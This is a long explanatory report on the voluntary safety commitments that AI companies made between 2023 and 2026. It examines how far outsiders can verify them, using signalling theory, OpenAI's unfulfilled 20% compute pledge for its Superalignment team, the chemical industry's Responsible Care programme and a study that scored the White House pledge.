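# AI Companies' Safety Commitments: The Gap Between Stated Support and Action, and How to Assess It

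## What have AI companies promised, and what counts as following through?

AI safety commitments are public statements in which an AI company says what it will or won't do to keep its systems from causing serious harm. Governments began to collect them in July 2023, when seven American companies made eight promises to the Biden White House. Companies made more at international summits in Britain and South Korea, then in the European Union, and in Washington again in September 2026. Most of these promises carry no penalty for breaking them. Their value depends on whether companies keep them and, for everyone else, on whether outsiders can check.

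The same few companies appear on nearly every list. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon develop models alongside their older businesses. xAI, which some recent news reports call SpaceXAI, is Elon Musk's AI company. Nvidia, best known for the chips the others use, has also signed some of the promises.

These companies' promises mostly concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. The definition of the frontier matters because a promise about frontier models doesn't cover other models. In the White House's original text, *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promises that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Under that wording, a company that trails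 its rivals could keep releasing models without those promises ever applying. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. Other definitions are based on danger. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) applies the term to highly capable AI that could pose severe risks to public safety.

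A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Britain launched one in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares three early frameworks. All three include conditions for halting development if the company's safeguards prove insufficient. All three also say the company intends to "explore" oversight by outsiders or boards, which falls well short of promising it.

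A system card, or model card, is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised this kind of public report for every significant new release within scope, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing.

### Support, promise, action

An endorsement is a company's public statement of support for an institution, law or principle that doesn't specify what the company itself will do. In a safety commitment, the company specifies what it will do. News coverage often conflates these two kinds of statement with each other and with actions that outsiders can see.

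OpenAI's response to one proposal shows the difference between an endorsement, a commitment and a visible action. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay proposing that leading developers take in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access to its internal systems, records or staff. He wanted them to have "ongoing, employee-like access", including a badge and a company laptop. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that the proposal was a "great idea" and that OpenAI would follow suit. The first statement is an endorsement, which doesn't oblige OpenAI to do anything. The second is a commitment, though a thin one as reported, with no start date and no list of what the evaluators may see. A visible action would be a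 named team of evaluators working in OpenAI's offices, preferably one that confirms this itself. The headline "OpenAI backs outside evaluators" could fairly describe any of the three.

A company follows through when it does what it committed to do, whether or not outsiders can see it. If OpenAI gave an outside team access and told no one, it would have followed through, but the public would have no grounds for giving it credit. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that it broke a promise, unless it promised to publish something. Wang and colleagues make the same point about the 2023 pledge, noting that only one of its eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to tell the public what they had done.

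### The main promises and their wording

Companies made six main sets of promises between July 2023 and September 2026.

| Date | Promise | Made by | Made to | Specific act? | Deadline? | Checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; nine more companies by July 2024 | US government | For some (outside testing, bug bounties, public reports); the rest are general aims | None | None |
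| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley testing statement | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI, jointly with governments | The governments present | None beyond a general responsibility to test | None | None |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 organisations at first, others later | British and South Korean governments | Yes: publish a safety framework; hold back models whose risks exceed its limits | Yes, for the framework: the next summit, in France | None |
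| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Most large developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI; Meta declined | European Commission | Yes: a safety framework and a report on each covered model | Yes, tied to a model's release | Yes: the EU's AI Office |
| 12 September 2026 and the days after | Embedded-evaluator pledges | Anthropic, then OpenAI | The public | Yes: employee-like access for outside evaluators | Anthropic: at once; OpenAI: none reported | None reported |
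| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | President Trump, who also signed | Yes: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Added on 3 December: 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor that each company hires |

AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some of the promises called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

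The Bletchley statement is the commitment people most often remember as stronger than it was. It came out of a meeting of governments and companies at Bletchley Park in England, and the full text is in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models and stated a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes of the session into practice. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests, but no company promised to give a safety institute a model before release. Most of the plans in the document are for governments, which intended to invest in testing capacity "depending on their circumstances". The UK government's own press release described an agreement that governments have a role in seeing that outside testing happens, which is also not a promise of access.

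Yet Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let outsiders test their systems before release (pre-deployment testing), and Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the British institute that access. These reports and the published statement could both be accurate if the companies gave assurances that the statement left out, but nobody can show a breach from the statement alone. The agreement described in the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) seems closer to an explicit promise of access. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their new models before public release.

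The Seoul commitments are much firmer, with a specific action and a deadline. Sixteen organisations from several continents signed the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in an unofficial copy. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France, which took place in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and explain how the company would keep below them. In the extreme case, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if stated safeguards are not in place.

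Several clauses loosen it. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. Its approach "may evolve in the future", as long as it publicly explains why. It agrees to tell the public how it carries out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. It also agrees to explain how, "if at all", outsiders scrutinize its work, so a company with no outside scrutiny can comply by saying so.

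A fair number of developers did publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers frameworks that twelve developers published after the summit. More organisations also joined the commitments, the last of them by 7 February 2025, according to the update log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Publication is one of the easier promises to verify because anyone can download the documents, but it is harder to check whether the companies follow them.

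Unlike the other five, the EU Code of Practice is a way of complying with a law, the EU's AI Act, so a regulator oversees it.

The Accord of September 2026 falls in between. Its signatories declared that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to the text quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) from The Western Journal, a conservative outlet. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they agreed to outside audits, but not to a common or government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. A White House statement nine weeks later, summarised in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), set the dates. The companies "agreed" to form an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, but only "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review their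 compliance by 31 January 2027. A company that misses the December deadline has therefore broken its commitment, but a company whose committee doesn't meet until March can still say it tried to meet the January date.

### Five ways a gap can arise

When a company does less than its public statements led people to expect, at least five different things may have happened.

1. The company never turned its support into a commitment. At Bletchley, companies recognised the importance of testing with governments and promised no one a model to test.
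2. The commitment is too vague to test. In 2023 the White House signatories committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", with no measure of what an empowered team would be.
3. The company acted but did not disclose it. A company may well run the insider-threat programme that it promised in 2023 and keep quiet about it for security reasons.
4. The company did not act. Politico's report of April 2024 is an example: three of four developers had not yet given the British institute the access that they had reportedly agreed to.
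5. The company rewrote the commitment before it fell due. A Seoul signatory could raise its own risk threshold shortly before a new model would cross it, publish its reasons, and point to the clause that lets its approach evolve.

Disputes are often entirely about which of these categories a case belongs in. Politico's finding counts as inaction only if the developers promised access. If they agreed to nothing beyond the published Bletchley statement, the same three companies had only endorsed testing, and they should be criticized for promising too little.

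Undisclosed action and inaction are even harder to tell apart, because in both cases outsiders find no documents. Wang and colleagues assessed the White House pledge using indicators, which are specific, checkable questions about parts of a commitment. They gave a company zero on an indicator whenever they could not find sufficient public evidence from the company itself. They acknowledge that a company may have good security reasons for silence, or may lack the authority to reveal what it has shared with a government. They also argue, plausibly, that most companies could disclose more than they do without harming themselves.

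The early pledges were vague, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds the same problem in the frameworks that companies wrote after Seoul, where loose wording makes it difficult to predict what a company will decide or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. A company can therefore meet the Seoul deadline by publishing a framework that no one can hold it to.

### Why voluntary promises carry so much weight in the United States

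In early December 2026 the United States still had no general federal law on frontier models. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, reported that bills and drafts were circulating, but that there was no consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation. On the same day, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

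Congress may not pass an AI law soon. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but President Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing", stays in the White House. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until 18 months later, in the middle of 2028.

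For now, the companies' own promises are the closest thing the United States has to a national standard for their conduct. The Biden administration meant them to serve this purpose, though for a shorter time. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action", and the signatories said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but, as Wang and colleagues note, no one undid the companies' commitments. Read literally, the 2023 promises still stand, although a company might argue that state law has superseded parts of them.

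The US government can act on AI safety even without a general law. In June 2026 it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which in effect took them off the market until the company had worked with officials on their security, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). By August the administration also had a voluntary framework for evaluating models, which it declined to publish. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an aggregator's summary, reports a binding federal rule of 9 October on reporting security incidents, though the penalties are unclear. That report needs confirmation, since AP in December still listed mandatory incident reporting among the proposals before Congress.

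Some states have already passed laws. Tam's *United States* lists California's transparency act, in effect since January 2026, and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027. The California act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, the same kind of document that the Seoul signatories had voluntarily promised less than two years earlier.

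## Why is a safety statement hard to judge from outside?

A company can publish the same safety promise whether or not it intends to keep it. The public can read the promise immediately but learns how the company acted only later, if at all. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem in hiring, trade and war, and they have fairly precise accounts of when to believe a speaker who has a reason to exaggerate.

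### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such a statement when the speaker knows more and has slightly different goals.

Suppose a company knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the company wants them 0.1 looser. If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would slightly understate each one, so the regulator can't trust them. The company can credibly report no more than whether the danger is "low" (below 0.7) or "high" (above 0.7). The regulator responds to "low" with a strictness of 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. At a danger of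 exactly 0.7, the company wants a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so either word serves it equally well. At every other value, it does better with the honest word. As the gap between the strictness each side wants grows, "low" covers more of the scale, until at a gap of 0.25 it covers the whole scale and the regulator learns nothing.

Cheap talk can carry some information as long as the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. AI companies share the public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe. But they may also want looser rules and earlier releases than the public would choose, and their statements on those points deserve less trust.

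A costly signal is an action that costs an insincere company more than a sincere one, which makes it evidence of intent. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. Employers can't observe ability, but if able people find it easier to earn a degree, the degree can identify them even if they learned nothing useful. If a degree were equally hard for everyone, able and less able applicants would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it. Similarly, a company's heavy spending on safety is little evidence of sincerity if an insincere rival would find the publicity equally worth the money.

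Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts rough sizes on this. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Start from even odds that a company is sincere. Suppose that 95% of sincere companies would publicly endorse outside testing, and that 85% of insincere ones would too. Among the companies that make the statement, the sincere share is

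0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%

which is hardly better than the coin toss the reader started with. Now take an action, such as delaying a profitable release until outsiders have finished testing. Suppose that 60% of sincere companies would do this and 10% of insincere ones. The sincere share among those that delay is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 86%

A sceptic who starts at 20% ends at about 22% after the statement and 60% after the action. Refusing to make the statement is more informative than making it, because a refusal lowers a 50% estimate to 25%. Ten independent statements of this strength would raise a 50% estimate to about 75%, but a company usually makes its tenth statement for the same reasons as its first, so the later ones add almost nothing.

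### Four kinds of cost

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender would lose something if it failed to keep its promise, which is looser than Spence's idea. They sort signals by four kinds of cost, using a scheme from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Quek derived the scheme for relations between states by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next.

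| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Does its later conduct change the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | Promising in public to test every new model |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Building a large testing facility |
| Instalment costs | Later, often in stages | No | Committing to years of outside verification |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes: it can recover some of the cost by following through | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

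Nearly all the promises that AI companies made between 2023 and 2026 work, if they work at all, by tying the company's hands, which means that breaking them later carries a penalty. The promises are easy to make, and the penalty is mostly embarrassment. Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs persuaded people only when they were high, and low-cost versions of these signals did no better than cost-free ones. Reducible costs added credibility even when they were low. The experiments measured whether people believed a signal, so they don't show whether the sender deserved to be believed. A company could also use the results to find the least costly gesture that convinces people.

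In their industry case study, Imbrie and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of its chatbot Claude as an example of instalment costs, because the company accepted the loss of future revenue. Amodei has since said, according to NDTV, that Anthropic had the model in 2022, before ChatGPT, and feared that releasing it would "kick off an arms race". The delay was real and probably expensive, but the evidence for the motive is largely the company's own account, and a company might also delay because its product isn't ready.

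*The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes a more recent case. In April 2026, it reports, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a selected group of technology partners, declining to release the model to the public because it could attack computer systems. This looks more like the 60-and-10 action than the 95-and-85 statement, but an insincere company would also have had some reason to hold back a model that could get it into serious trouble.

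Even a strong signal can go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes this problem for governments that want to reassure their rivals. The standard models assume that the sender's intentions stay fixed, but in practice leaders change or change their minds. The stakes can also grow until a penalty that once looked large is small compared with the gain from breaking the promise. Both problems also apply to AI companies. Holding back a chatbot in 2022 is evidence about Anthropic's leaders in 2022, when the company had far less revenue to lose.

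### What outsiders normally cannot see

All of this assumes that the listener can observe the action. For several of the matters that companies make promises about, outsiders usually can't.

- The security of model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A company can't describe its defences in detail without helping thieves.
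- The computing power that goes to safety research. Outsiders can read the papers that a safety team publishes, but they rarely learn how many chips it had or what it asked for and didn't get.
- Models that the company uses only internally. A model that never leaves the company may never have a system card. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants companies to have to tell the government about severe risks from internal use for this reason.
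- Incidents. The company is often the first to know about a break-in or a misbehaving model, and unless a law sets a deadline, it chooses when to tell anyone else.

System cards give outsiders more information, but specialists who study them are still relying on the company's account of itself. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were, but did not evaluate the models directly.

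### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team sounded unusually exact, yet it is the clearest example of a promise that outsiders couldn't check. On 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI announced the team, to be led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team would work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of making AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Compute means computing power, mostly in the form of specialised chips.

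People read that phrase differently from the start. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* took it to mean a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that day. The South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of what the company had secured "over the next four years", which could be far more, since OpenAI kept buying. "To date" favours the smaller reading. On that reading, the promise excluded any compute OpenAI acquired later, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the total as the company acquired more chips.

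The schedule was unclear too. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The team might get 20 units a year, or 80 over the four years. It might instead get 20 in total, either as 5 units a year or as 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never learned which kind of schedule applied.

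OpenAI also did not specify who would receive the compute. In the announcement's subtitle, it dedicated the compute "to this effort", in a sentence about starting the new team. In the body, it dedicated the compute to solving the problem and expected "many teams" to contribute. A company lawyer could use the second wording to argue that work elsewhere in OpenAI counted towards the 20%, and even that closing the team did not break the promise.

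OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. A few days later, Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received the compute. They said it drew on the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and got far less than promised. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but the sources said senior staff routinely turned down this team's requests. Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever took part, while one said it had been there from the beginning.

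OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had replied to Leike on social media but gave no figure for compute. They thanked him and said that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. According to Kahn, they described an approach based more on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones.

There is good evidence that the team got much less compute than it had expected. Several people gave compatible accounts, and a former head of the team had complained under his own name. But their requests had lost out in a budget fight, and no internal record has confirmed the amounts. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the promise as written. The sources said that the team never had close to 20% of the secured compute, but a schedule of 5% a year wouldn't have given it 20% in its first ten months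 either. On the most generous reading, OpenAI had until July 2027 to deliver. The rejected requests count against that reading, because a company planning to provide most of the compute later would have little reason to refuse the team's early requests and then disband it. OpenAI could have settled much of the dispute by publishing how it calculated the 20% and how much it had allocated.

No outsider could have done that calculation. OpenAI hadn't published the total, the amount used for alignment, a counting method or a date for reporting progress, and it hadn't named anyone to check. Without those details, the 20% commitment, though it looked measurable, was closer to the vague promises in the White House pledge that companies made the same month.

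### How inside information gets out

Kahn explains that the sources for the compute story spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity, or both. OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements with a non-disparagement clause. Under the agreements, OpenAI could take back vested equity from people who publicly criticized the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Staff also heard that they would forfeit their equity if they refused to sign.

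After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman said he hadn't known about the equity provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was changing its paperwork. Later that month, the company told former employees it was releasing them from the clause, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

If former OpenAI staff stood to lose much of their wealth by complaining publicly, they were likely to stay silent whether or not the company was keeping its promises. Few public complaints in the earlier period would then be barely any evidence that all was well, even though OpenAI never carried out its threat.

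In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism about risk, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

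Later in 2024, OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns, and California's transparency act now gives some staff at large developers legal protection. Outsiders can see from a published policy which channels employees have, but to learn how managers treat the people who use them, they still depend on someone inside being willing to talk.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

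A promise like OpenAI's may undergo what the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan called decoupling. In 1977 they argued that organisations adopt the formal structures society expects of them, such as policies, programmes and departments, partly to appear legitimate, and keep those structures apart from daily work when they would get in its way. This can happen without anyone lying. The people who announced the superalignment team may have meant every word, while the company may have kept allocating chips through its quarterly budget much as before.

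AI companies have made large public safety promises only since 2023, so the best tests of decoupling come from older industries. American chemical manufacturers launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, a few years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the whole industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The manufacturers' trade association required its members to adopt the programme, which had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

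Like today's safety frameworks, the codes let each company choose its own targets. They told companies which functions to carry out but set no pollution limits. Members assessed their own progress every year and their chief executives signed the results, but no outsider had to verify them. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time King and Lenox published their evaluation, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000, the association had expelled no one for falling short.

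King and Lenox could check the results because federal law required factories to report their toxic emissions. They used records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that level. They averaged the factory scores to get a score for each firm, then compared how members' and non-members' scores changed.

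Dirtier firms were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they warned against concluding that the programme made members worse. They were more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that had nothing to do with the programme.

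Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) later used a different method and found a worse result. It studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants.

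The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Over the same years, participation reduced accidents by an estimated 0.66 to 2.99 per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A similar split could appear in AI, where companies have strong reasons of their own to prevent theft of model weights but weaker ones to pay for research that benefits everyone.

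The industry responded to the criticism by changing the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. Third-party certification became mandatory in 2005, but there is little evidence that it worked. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, examined 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents either.

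The industry still publishes favourable numbers. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 45% fall in members' sulphur oxide emissions since 2017. It also shows a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants, as more facilities reported them. Without a comparison group, readers can't tell how much of either change the programme caused.

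The certification results are a reason for caution about the White House Accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. An auditor may confirm that a management system exists without changing what the company does. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", and pointed to the American nuclear power industry. That industry's association also set standards for its own members, apparently with much more success, but it was backed by a federal regulator that could inspect a plant or shut it down. Researchers could at least test Responsible Care against public emissions data. There is no comparable public record of how much compute AI companies give to safety or how well they protect their weights.

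### When public statements do bind a company

Some scholars think this picture underrates public promises. King and Lenox note that even without formal penalties, an industry code can work through shaming, by changing what managers consider normal, or by spreading good practice. Responsible Care's organisers relied on chief executives feeling embarrassed in front of their peers if their companies lagged behind. The programme's results suggest that embarrassment wasn't enough to cut pollution there, but they don't rule out that it could work elsewhere.

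Reputation can make a promise credible if the company expects to need trust later. Patell and Guest argue that this happens between states, where others are readier to believe a government with a record of restraint, and a government that values that record has a reason not to spoil it. But the penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the promise, or an insincere government can wait until breaking it is to its advantage. Similarly, an AI company may gain more from taking the lead in a new generation of models than it loses in goodwill.

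A safety promise carries more weight with the people it helps recruit than with the general public. OpenAI ended its superalignment announcement by asking researchers and engineers to apply. People who join a company because of a promise can see much of what happens to it, and they are expensive to replace. Leike resigned and said why, and at least six safety researchers besides him and Sutskever had left OpenAI in the months before. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle very advanced AI responsibly. Staff can also use a published promise in arguments with managers long before anyone resigns. Outsiders rarely see those arguments, so some promises may have done more good than is visible in the public record.

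Staff pressure also has limits. It didn't get the superalignment team the compute it was promised. A promise that depends on one senior person's standing can fail without anyone deciding to break it. According to Kahn's sources, the team lost its only effective advocate when Sutskever stopped working at the company after the board fight.

A written promise also stays on record after a company's attitude changes. Journalists could report a shortfall in 2024 because OpenAI had published a figure of 20% in 2023, and a court or regulator may later treat a company's public claims as statements that customers and investors were entitled to rely on. This scrutiny gives careful companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI attracted more criticism over its figure than companies that had never published one, although some of them may have devoted a smaller share to the same problem.

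## How much of the 2023 White House pledge can be shown to have been kept?

Wang and colleagues searched what all sixteen signatories of the White House pledge had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that the companies had kept its eight promises. They found it for slightly more than half of the items they checked. The true rate could be a good deal higher, because companies may have taken steps they did not disclose.

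### What the companies promised

Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) groups the commitments under safety, security and trust. In the table below, the first two commitments concern safety, the next two security and the last four trust. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its flaws. The average is the share of possible points that the sixteen companies earned in the study's preprint.

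| Commitment | What the companies said they would do | Indicators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have internal and outside teams test models for risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous control of systems and harm to society | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | 4 | 50% |
| Model-weight security | Protect unreleased weights through cybersecurity, safeguards against insiders and limits on access | 3 | 17% |
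| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can tell where they came from | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish each model's capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety results | 7 | 64% |
| Societal-risk research | Empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, protect children | 4 | 55% |
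| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach students, workers and citizens about AI | 3 | 35% |

### From a sentence to a score

The pledge doesn't specify what would count as keeping it, so Wang and colleagues had to decide. They turned 30 phrases from the text into yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies, making 480 judgements. A company earned a point only if its own documents contained the evidence, so news reports, leaks and outside analyses didn't count. Wang and colleagues thought this was fairer because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish.

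Wang and colleagues began with each company's main documents, such as system cards, technical reports and blog posts. For each of the 480 pairs, they also searched with Perplexity, an AI search service, and checked the documents it found. Two of the four researchers then scored every pair separately. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four settled the other 117 by discussion. The paper calls 75.6% "substantial agreement", which seems generous, because two people who each gave points to a random half of the pairs would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's ambiguous wording.

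The seventh commitment, on societal risks, is an example of that ambiguity. Its title is about research, but the companies commit "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing AI's risks proactively. Wang and colleagues made four indicators, one for each item except the last. To pass the indicator on teams, a company has to identify a trust and safety team, and its documents have to show that the team has adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

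Google scores four out of four. It gets the point for teams because its trust and safety team carries out impact assessments before a launch, and the other three because it publishes research on safety and privacy and works with child-protection groups. Anthropic gets two points, for its safety research and for reporting child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The appendix records no relevant evidence that Anthropic had advanced privacy or empowered a trust and safety team. OpenAI also gets no point for teams. It had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but Wang and colleagues found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team.

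Google scores 100% on this commitment and Anthropic 50% because, on two indicators, Google had published something suitable and the search found nothing suitable from Anthropic. Few people would conclude from these scores that Google does twice as much about AI's societal risks.

Companies also don't lose points for conduct that contradicts a commitment. Meta gets the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, even though, as Wang and colleagues point out, the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

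### Which companies and promises scored well

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The average differs between versions of the paper. The preprint's table adds up to 251 of 480 points, or 52.3%. In the conference proceedings, Wang and colleagues give 53.3%, which is 256 points. Two of the five extra points come from information sharing between companies, where nine companies pass instead of seven. The other three come from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The preprint's table gives it zero for model-weight security, but the appendix gives it full credit by default because, as far as the authors know, it doesn't develop frontier models. This difference in Palantir's score is also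 why the average for weight security is 17% in the abstracts, with 11 companies on zero, but 22.9% in the text of the proceedings. If Palantir keeps its default points, ten companies are on zero.

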